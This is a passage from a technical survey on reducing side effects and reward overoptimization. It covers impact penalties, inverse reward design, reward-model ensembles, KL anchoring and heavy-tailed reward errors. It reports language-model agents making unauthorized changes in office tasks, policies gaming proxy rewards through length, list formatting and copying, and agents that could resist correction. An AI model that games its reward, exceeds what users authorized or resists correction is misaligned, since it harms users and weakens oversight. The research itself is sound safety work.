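| Building, new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | about equal | about 75% |

The researchers tuned AUP only on the first task, so the other three are a fairer test. Results also depended on which boards the program generated. In separate runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO.

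A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state reduced side effects more than AUP did in two of the three tasks where the world stayed still unless the agent disturbed it, but it earned less reward. In the task where cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned nothing and wandered, as one would expect with a starting-state baseline in a changing world.

It is not clear why AUP worked so well with one auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. If so, adding more auxiliary rewards should help, or at least do no harm, but the agents did worse with four or eight. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving.

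### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is harmless in all of these tasks, but not in driving. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an agent that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The stepwise baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current moment, which here means a moving car with nobody steering. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

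If doing nothing would lead to a crash, the inaction baseline distorts the penalty in two ways. Steering safely counts as a large deviation, so a high λ pushes the agent toward the crash. The agent also gets no penalty for harm that the crash would have caused anyway, such as spilling coffee in the car in Krakovna and colleagues' example of driving on a winding road. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, and Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe. Either would work, but someone then has to supply a trusted policy, which an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

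Lindner and colleagues raise two further problems. First, in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction, so a penalty strong enough to matter can stop the agent from acting at all. Second, some offsetting is desirable, but the stepwise baseline with simulated futures does not reward it. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it.

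### Treating the written reward as evidence

Side effects often occur because a designer forgot something. An impact measure guards against this without inferring what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes the uncertainty route. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and as reliable only in the environments the designer was thinking of. In the paper's example, a designer who expects only grass and dirt writes a reward for a robot, which then encounters lava.

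They assume that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses. Let w be a candidate for the true weights, and let φ be the average features of the routes that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows the written reward. Then

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(b · w·φ) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior, b is the designer's assumed skill, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make every route look good. There is no lava in training, so the lava entry of φ is zero and the weight on lava drops out. The designer's reward leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before, even though it now knows more about grass and dirt.

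Suppose the robot believes the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves 3 units. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of candidate weights and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. This pessimism sends the robot around the lava.

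Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. In the two simpler versions, the robot could observe terrain types directly. One had a lava feature that never appeared in training, and the other had two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava. In both, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did about as well when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava feature. When the designer's reward depended on a classifier with categories only for grass, dirt and targets, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

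Planning for the worst case also needs an anchor, in the form of a reference point that counts as zero. Without one, adding a constant to every feature can change which route has the best worst case, though it does not change which has the highest expected reward. If the starting position counts as zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is, much as it would with an inaction baseline. If the average features of training count as zero, it falls back on routes like those it took in training. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with reference features as one way to compute a cautious policy.

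The method has a weakness that impact measures lack. Krakovna and colleagues note that it assumes the written reward is correct in the training environment. If the training rooms contained vases and the designer forgot to penalize breaking them, the robot would infer that breaking them is acceptable. The method also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect asking the designer questions to be the better use of the robot's uncertainty.

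### What the auxiliary rewards stand for

The auxiliary rewards in AUP look arbitrary, but they have a purpose. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, explains the hope that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one. That sounds like caution about an unknown reward, and Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, show how far the resemblance goes. They consider an agent that does not know the true goal R but has a probability p of learning it at each step. Until then, its best policy maximizes

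R̄(s) − p/(1−p) · E_R[ V_R(s_idle) − V_R(s) ],

with a discount factor of (1−p)γ. R̄ is the average reward over the possible goals, V_R(s) is the most that the agent could earn from state s if the goal were R, and s_idle is the state after the same time without action. (If inaction has random results, V_R(s_idle) is an average over them.) This looks like an impact penalty with the inaction baseline, and λ becomes p/(1−p), or about 0.11 if p is 0.1.

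But the term with s_idle is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The rest is a bonus for keeping goals attainable. Uncertainty about the goal is therefore a reason to protect many goals, but not a reason to treat doing nothing as special.

The derivation does not justify AUP's exact penalty either. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and an action raises the attainable value of one by 12 and lowers that of the other by 10. The average rises by 1, so the action scores well under the formula above. A pessimist who looks at the worse-off goal would reject it because of the loss of 10. AUP averages the absolute changes, so its penalty before scaling is 11. The derivation supports caution only as hedging between goals, which is weaker than pessimism, while AUP is stricter because it also penalizes gains. The reason is again the off-switch. Turner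 and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own ability to achieve goals may prevent people from correcting it. That danger comes from the agent's power, and uncertainty about which goal is right does not remove it.

The two methods also respond differently to evidence. If the training maps in Lavaland had included lava, the robot would have learned whether to avoid it, and its caution about lava would have shrunk. AUP's penalty stays the same unless someone changes the auxiliary rewards, just as the distance penalty in Buckman and colleagues' gridworld did not depend on the amount of data. A designer could narrow this gap by choosing goals that people are likely to have. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for staying able to do later tasks, and suggests using human feedback to learn what those tasks are.

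### Side effects of language-model agents

A language model that sends email or edits files can't calculate attainable values for random goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace the attainable values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. If g_i(s,a) is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a baseline action, the penalty is

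Σ_i |g_i(s,a) − g_i(s,a₀)|.

Their method also adjusts λ during use. After each step, λ changes by 0.1 times the difference between the violation count and a target rate. With a target of 10%, one avoidable violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. They prove that the long-run rate stays at or below the target, whatever situations arise, as long as the baseline action never causes a violation and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it.

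The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were the overseers. The results for one game are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
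| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The games have no action that does nothing, so the baseline was the option with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted. This made the baseline safe by definition. On a highway, defining it this way would require already knowing the safest action. Overman and Bayati also say that a method that controls an average rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

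Other work keeps the idea of reversibility and drops the auxiliary goals. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far an agent's tool call can be undone. A call with an exact inverse can get the highest score, one that can only be compensated for gets less, and one with effects outside the system gets zero. As *Can You Undo It?* (2026) explains, POLAR rejects calls that score below a threshold. This blocks an email to the wrong person, but it also blocks a correct email, since neither can be taken back. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead ranks low impact, measured by a version of AUP, below deference to people, access to the off-switch and truthfulness, but above the task itself, so no task reward can outweigh it.

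*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects against what the user authorized. It tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% when the request was ambiguous, for instance when two emails fit the user's description. Under both routes, an agent that is unsure what the user wants should ask and change nothing in the meantime. The models' instructions told them to do this. Training may not fix the problem easily. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions of an agent learned to ask which contact the user meant.

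## Reward-model ensembles and the KL penalty in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers usually anchor the model with a KL penalty, but they can also train several reward models and penalize answers on which those reward models disagree. Experiments comparing the two methods show that ensembles reduce overoptimization and can work with a much weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needs. Ensembles fail when all the reward models make the same mistake.

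### How RLHF works

RLHF usually has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers, often written by people. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically PPO, trains the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for diverging from the reference policy, which is the model from the first step.

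Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

A one-point difference in reward means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a two-point difference means 88%. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt does not change the predictions.

### A gold reward in place of people

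To measure overoptimization, researchers need the true reward of a very large number of answers, and human judgments on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its scores, the gold rewards, as the true reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

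The gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the curves well:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, if the peak comes at 5 nats, the whole gain is gone by 20. The formula was chosen using results with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it held when tested up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

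Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did before the gold reward peaked. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. A policy can move far in directions that don't affect the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially.

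Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the penalty stopped the policy sooner, much as ending training early would, but did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the policy's starting point. It raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty had some restraint.

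Normally distributed random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If the gold reward and an independent error in the proxy are both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Optimization would then be less effective than it looked, but it would not lower the gold reward on average. The errors must therefore either have a different distribution or be systematic.

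### How far the data allow a policy to move

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of those answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average reward above the reference policy's by more than

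σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit on K holds because a policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The limit on M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average.

If p is 0.001, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons justifies moving about 5.3 nats, for a gain of at most 3.3σ, and a million comparisons justify 7.6 nats, for a gain of at most 3.9σ. Moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and reward model comes within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy. In their tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula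 explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward.

This formula lets developers relax the anchor as data accumulate, whereas the distance penalty in Buckman and colleagues' gridworld is fixed. The anchor relaxes slowly, because the formula allows only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence for ten times as many comparisons.

### Five reward models and a weaker anchor

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-reward experiment with an ensemble of five proxies. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model 1.4 billion and most of the proxies 44 million. The five proxies learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human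 annotators often disagree at about that rate.

They tried three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean of the five scores
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance

Suppose all five models score an ordinary answer at 1. One model mistakenly scores a bad answer at 4, and the other four score it at 0.5. The bad answer's mean score is 1.2, so the mean rule ranks it above the ordinary answer. The other two rules rank it below, because its minimum score is 0.5 and its mean minus λ times the variance is 0.22 when λ = 0.5.

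In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, neither the minimum nor the mean-minus-variance rule showed any overoptimization, with or without label noise. The mean rule overoptimized when the labels were noisy. The ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average for single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In the harder test, PPO, the minimum and mean-minus-variance rules reduced overoptimization over 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating it required β = 0.2, twenty times as much, and the policy lost a considerable amount of gold reward.

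Measurements of disagreement help explain this. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times during training under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the mean-minus-variance rule. Without the variance penalty, the policy moved toward answers that some of the models overrated. Ensembles of four and five models worked about equally well, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

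Most PPO runs stayed below a distance of 150, but this figure is not comparable with the 8.4 nats for best-of-n. The two methods differ, and Coste and colleagues estimated the PPO distance as half the average squared log ratio, which can be far from the KL divergence when two policies differ a lot. The experiments also use the gold model's scores to judge the policies, so if the gold model and a proxy both reward some useless feature, exploiting that feature counts as an improvement.

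### Reward models with the same pretraining

All five of those proxies started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, which changed its starting weights and the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with a source text. For the first two, the reward models learned from human preferences.

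All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. But when the researchers used one of them to choose the best of several answers, reward models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen answers much lower scores than reward models from the same run did. On the first two tasks, two models from different runs gave their top scores to different answers, out of 16, more than half the time. The gap between runs did not disappear with larger models. A second reward model from the same pretraining run is therefore a weak check, because it tends to share the first one's errors.

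Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, so one model in an ensemble might score every answer 10 points lower than the other models do. The minimum score would then always come from that model, and the others would have no effect. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

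They then compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run. They used a larger reward model, fine-tuned on the same data, to measure the win rate of the new answers against those of the initial policy. On Reddit summaries, with the largest proxy reward models and best-of-n sampling, the win rate was 85.3% for a single model on average, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. Best-of-n used at most 64 answers, which limited the KL divergence from the initial policy to about 3.2 nats.

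Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and the judge's scores sometimes fell while the training objective kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs, where it occurred only with the smallest reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimization than evaluation with the first judge. A judge trained on the same data as the reward models can share their errors and fail to detect overoptimization.

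Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion than Coste and colleagues, probably partly because their methods differed. Eisenstein's group used human preferences and trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste's group used labels from a gold model and tracked the reward over a fixed number of steps.

### Exploits that every model rewards

Even the more varied ensembles missed some exploits:

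- As a helpful assistant, the policy came to give about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format.
- On Reddit posts, its summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source.
- When training rewarded agreement with the source text, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain an error.

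The ensemble in this analysis averaged its members' scores. The minimum rule might have reduced the list exploit, because only three of the five members, when used alone, led to lists in about half of the answers. It would have helped less with the factual summaries, where every member led to short answers without numbers. Across all the experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum rule performed worse than the other rules.

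Agreement among reward models is weak evidence that a score is right, because the models may share an error. Suppose each model's score is the true reward plus an error common to all the models and an error of its own. Subtracting one score from another cancels the shared error, so disagreement can reveal only the models' own errors. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.95 and each model's own error has one of 0.3, five models will typically differ by about 0.3, but the error of their average will have a standard deviation of 0.96. With 100 models it would still be 0.95, because averaging does not reduce the shared error.

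Optimization makes this worse by searching for answers that all the models overrate. In the preference data for Reddit summaries, the preferred summary was slightly longer on average. Suppose five reward models learn from such data to award between 0.18 and 0.22 points for each extra 100 words, when the extra words are actually worth nothing. For an answer with 1,000 extra words, they award between 1.8 and 2.2 points. The standard deviation of these awards is ten times larger than for 100 extra words, but still only about 0.14. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean leaves an unearned reward of about 1.86, which keeps rising with length.

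Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close decisions, but they underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers recommend looking for uncertainty measures that account for distance from the preference data.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead added five small sets of trainable parameters, known as LoRA adapters, to a single pretrained network. They also added a training term that pushes the adapters apart. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly as the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy increased to 50 nats, then did little to distinguish good answers from those of overoptimized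 policies at 50 to 100 nats. With the varied adapters, disagreement rose more gradually over the whole range.

Zhai and colleagues combined this uncertainty penalty with a KL penalty and scored the results using larger or more extensively trained reward models. On summaries, the combination reached a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF at a smaller KL divergence. However, the extra term barely changed how well the reward models' confidence matched their accuracy, and it cannot diversify what the shared network learned during pretraining. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may discourage good answers that are only slightly unusual.

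### Pessimism inside the reward model

A reward model can also be pessimistic without an ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

[score of its favorite answers − score of the reference policy's answers] + w · (prediction error on the human comparisons).

The method samples 64 answers from the initial language model and keeps the one the current reward model rates highest. Fine-tuning the reward model then lowers the scores of such answers unless the human comparisons support them. A larger w makes the reward model fit the comparisons more closely, which limits its pessimism.

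The researchers used PPO to train a language model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged how often the smaller model's summaries beat summaries written by people. The table gives this win rate and, in parentheses, the KL divergence from the reference policy. Before PPO, the win rate was 25.6%.

| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
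|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model caused the policy to collapse. The pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty than with it, which supports Xu and colleagues' argument that combining pessimism with a KL penalty can be too cautious. But the best result was only 0.6 percentage points above that of the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, and the policy moved about twelve times as far to reach it. Judged by these summaries alone, the new method makes the KL penalty unnecessary but hardly improves on it. A much weaker KL penalty, like the one that worked for Coste and colleagues, might do better than either.

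The method still depends on the reference policy, because the reward model is trained to be pessimistic relative to that policy's answers. The search for overrated answers also stayed fairly close to the reference policy. Choosing the best of 64 answers moves a policy at most about 3.2 nats in KL divergence, while PPO moved it 114. Xu and colleagues prove their guarantee for policies that choose the best of n answers, so the good result with PPO is experimental and may not hold on other tasks.

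They also trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Here the language model that had labeled the training data also judged the results, so its judgments were the true reward by definition. The pessimistic method without a KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary RLHF with one.

### Ensembles of policies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. The formula for the best anchored policy implies that the reward of an answer equals β · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so developers can train the policy itself to predict human choices. DPO can also overoptimize, and it has no separate reward model from which to subtract an uncertainty penalty.

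*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of policies instead. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. It then gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it. If three policies give an answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.02, its weight is 0.02. To sample from this combination, PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability divided by that policy's own. If the answer in this example were drawn from the first policy, it would have about a 7% chance of being accepted.

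Barla and colleagues tested PEPO on four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, mostly using a faster version that takes the minimum at each token instead of for the whole answer. Llama-3-70B compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of the initial model. The best win rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 76.1% with PEPO and 69.3% with DPO. For Mistral-7B, the best rates were 87.2% and 85.3%. When the smaller models were trained for about 12 passes through the data, DPO's win rate rose and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's stayed higher. The number of passes doesn't measure how far the policy moved in nats.

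PEPO also keeps an anchor, with β = 0.1, the same as for DPO. Its main advantage over a stronger anchor appears when the comparisons do not come from the reference policy. That was the case in these tests, where various models had written the answers. Barla and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a choice among three actions. The data policy takes the best action 93% of the time, so the data contain plenty of evidence about it, but the reference policy almost never takes it. A method that penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the reference treats the best action as highly uncertain and fails to choose it. PEPO chooses it once there are enough data, because its ensemble members agree.

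The proof behind PEPO covers problems with a finite set of prompts and answers. With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 answers and a 5% chance of error, it requires 59 policies, but the language-model experiments used only two to four, all of them adapters on one frozen network. Training the adapters on separate data can make their errors more independent, but the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they still share some errors because of their common pretraining.

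### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In their work on best-of-n sampling, Yu and colleagues measure uncertainty with a small network instead of by comparing reward models. They train the network to reproduce the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. It does this well for answers like those it has seen and badly for unusual ones, so they use its error as the penalty. This can flag an unusual answer even when every reward model would give it a high score.

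A language model with 3 billion parameters produced the answers, and a correct final answer counted as success, so there was no learned judge. The small network was trained only on typical answers to the school mathematics problems. At 512 samples, the policy moves about 5.2 nats. The table gives the accuracy at 512 samples for three ways of choosing among them.

| | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
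|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder tasks, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer. The reward model was so unreliable there that using even a penalized version of its score made the choices worse. Choosing by familiarity alone is close to anchoring, since it favors answers that resemble the language model's usual ones.

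The penalty depends on a network that reproduces the reward model's features well, but not too well. A larger network had about half the error of a smaller one, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. The larger network had also learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers, so it no longer distinguished them from ordinary ones. Using a random network's features instead of the reward model's worked much worse.

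Yu and colleagues describe a wordy, incorrect solution that ranked first out of 1,000 by reward alone and 996th after they subtracted the penalty. The solution also lacked the required final line, which probably made it look unfamiliar. A wrong answer in the usual format would be harder to catch, because the penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not whether it is correct.

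## Reward errors with heavy tails and the choice of distance

Because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even if a policy takes a very rare action thousands of times as often as the reference does. If the proxy reward is far too high for a few rare answers, the policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference in KL divergence. Other measures of distance prevent this under different conditions.

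### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL cost

A reward has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than every exponential function of t. The normal distribution has a light tail, while power laws, which often describe financial gains and losses, have heavy ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

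Suppose the reference policy's answers have a proxy reward of at least 1, which exceeds t with probability t⁻². The mean reward is 2. A new policy raises the probability of exceeding t to 10/t and otherwise keeps the answers in their old proportions. Answers above t have an average reward of 2t, so they add 10/t × 2t = 20 to the mean, which becomes about 22 for any large t. The KL divergence is

(10/t) · ln(10t) + (1 − 10/t) · ln[(1 − 10/t)/(1 − t⁻²)].

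This is 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000. The factor 10/t shrinks much faster than ln(10t) grows, so the KL divergence approaches zero while the gain in proxy reward stays at about 20. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would give a gain of about 2,000, and the KL divergence would still approach zero.

The true reward does not rise with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true reward has a light tail, its average can change only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. The policies in the example therefore end up no better than the reference. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

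The closed-form solution for anchoring also fails. It divides by a constant Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r̂/β). With a heavy tail, that average is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. At t = 1,000, training would have to find answers that the reference gives one time in a million. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some do by adjusting β during training. The policy can then raise its proxy reward at the same KL divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme.

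Capping the reward prevents this result. If the proxy in the example could not exceed 100, the gain would be about 1 at t = 1,000 and 0.001 at t = 1,000,000. But a cap can also cause errors. A stock-trading agent, for example, would have no reason to prefer a huge profit to one that just reaches the cap. A cap also does not stop ordinary overoptimization, in which the proxy's errors are moderate but common.

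### Light-tailed errors

If the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. For example, if both follow a standard normal distribution and β is the weight of the penalty, the best anchored policy has a true reward of 1/β and a KL divergence of 1/β².

This result depends on the errors being independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal and the proxy has large normal errors, but only on answers of middling quality. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its value before selection, even though the proxy is unbiased, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues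 suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens to best-of-n sampling when the true reward has a maximum. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the proxy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus an independent error. As the number of samples grows:

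- With normal errors, accuracy approaches 100%.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, accuracy levels off. If the error has a scale of 1, an extreme score multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, so the limit is 73%.
- With errors from a Student t-distribution, which has power-law tails, accuracy rises and then returns to 50%. An extreme score says almost nothing about the answer, because a huge error could have produced it either way.

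Even normally distributed errors can push accuracy below random choice if they are larger for wrong answers than for right ones, because the highest scores then come mostly from wrong answers.

### Tail tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B, a reward model based on Llama, and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model based on Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama answers looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

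Random samples seldom include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with a base reward of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward, whereas the exploit in the theorem gains a large reward with little KL divergence.

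The 16,000 answers sampled in these tests contain little information about anything rarer than one answer in 16,000, yet a policy needs a KL divergence of only ln 16,000, or about 9.7 nats, to concentrate on answers that rare. In the summary experiments by Xu and colleagues, training without a KL penalty moved policies more than 100 nats. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed score suggests light-tailed errors but does not show that the errors are independent of quality.

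Later results confirm that the shape of the score distribution is a poor guide. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers, choosing among up to 32 answers. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One of the six used Starling 7B, apparently the same model that had looked light-tailed, and its accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points as the number of samples rose from one to 32. The spread of the top scores was no better than guessing at predicting where limiting the number of samples would help. Measures that compared the scores with correct answers predicted this very well, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well as a measure confined to the top scores.

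Optimization can also produce extreme rewards that sampling misses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to attack a reward model with token sequences that need not make sense. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The reward from the attacked model kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

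### What each distance rules out

The KL divergence is the average of ln ρ under the new policy, where ρ is the density ratio, and the chi-squared (χ²) divergence is the average of ρ − 1 under the same policy. If the new policy makes an action 10,000 times as likely as the trusted model does, ln ρ is 9.2 and ρ − 1 is 9,999. Making the action another ten times as likely adds only 2.3 to ln ρ but multiplies ρ − 1 by about ten.

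The table applies four distances to the policies in the example. The last column gives the condition on the reference policy's rewards under which a fixed limit on the distance also limits the average proxy reward.

| Distance | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 | Limits the proxy reward if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.00001 | the reward has a maximum |
| KL divergence | 0.08 | 0.00015 | the tail is light |
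| χ² divergence | 100 | 100 | the variance is finite |
| Largest density ratio | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | the mean is finite |

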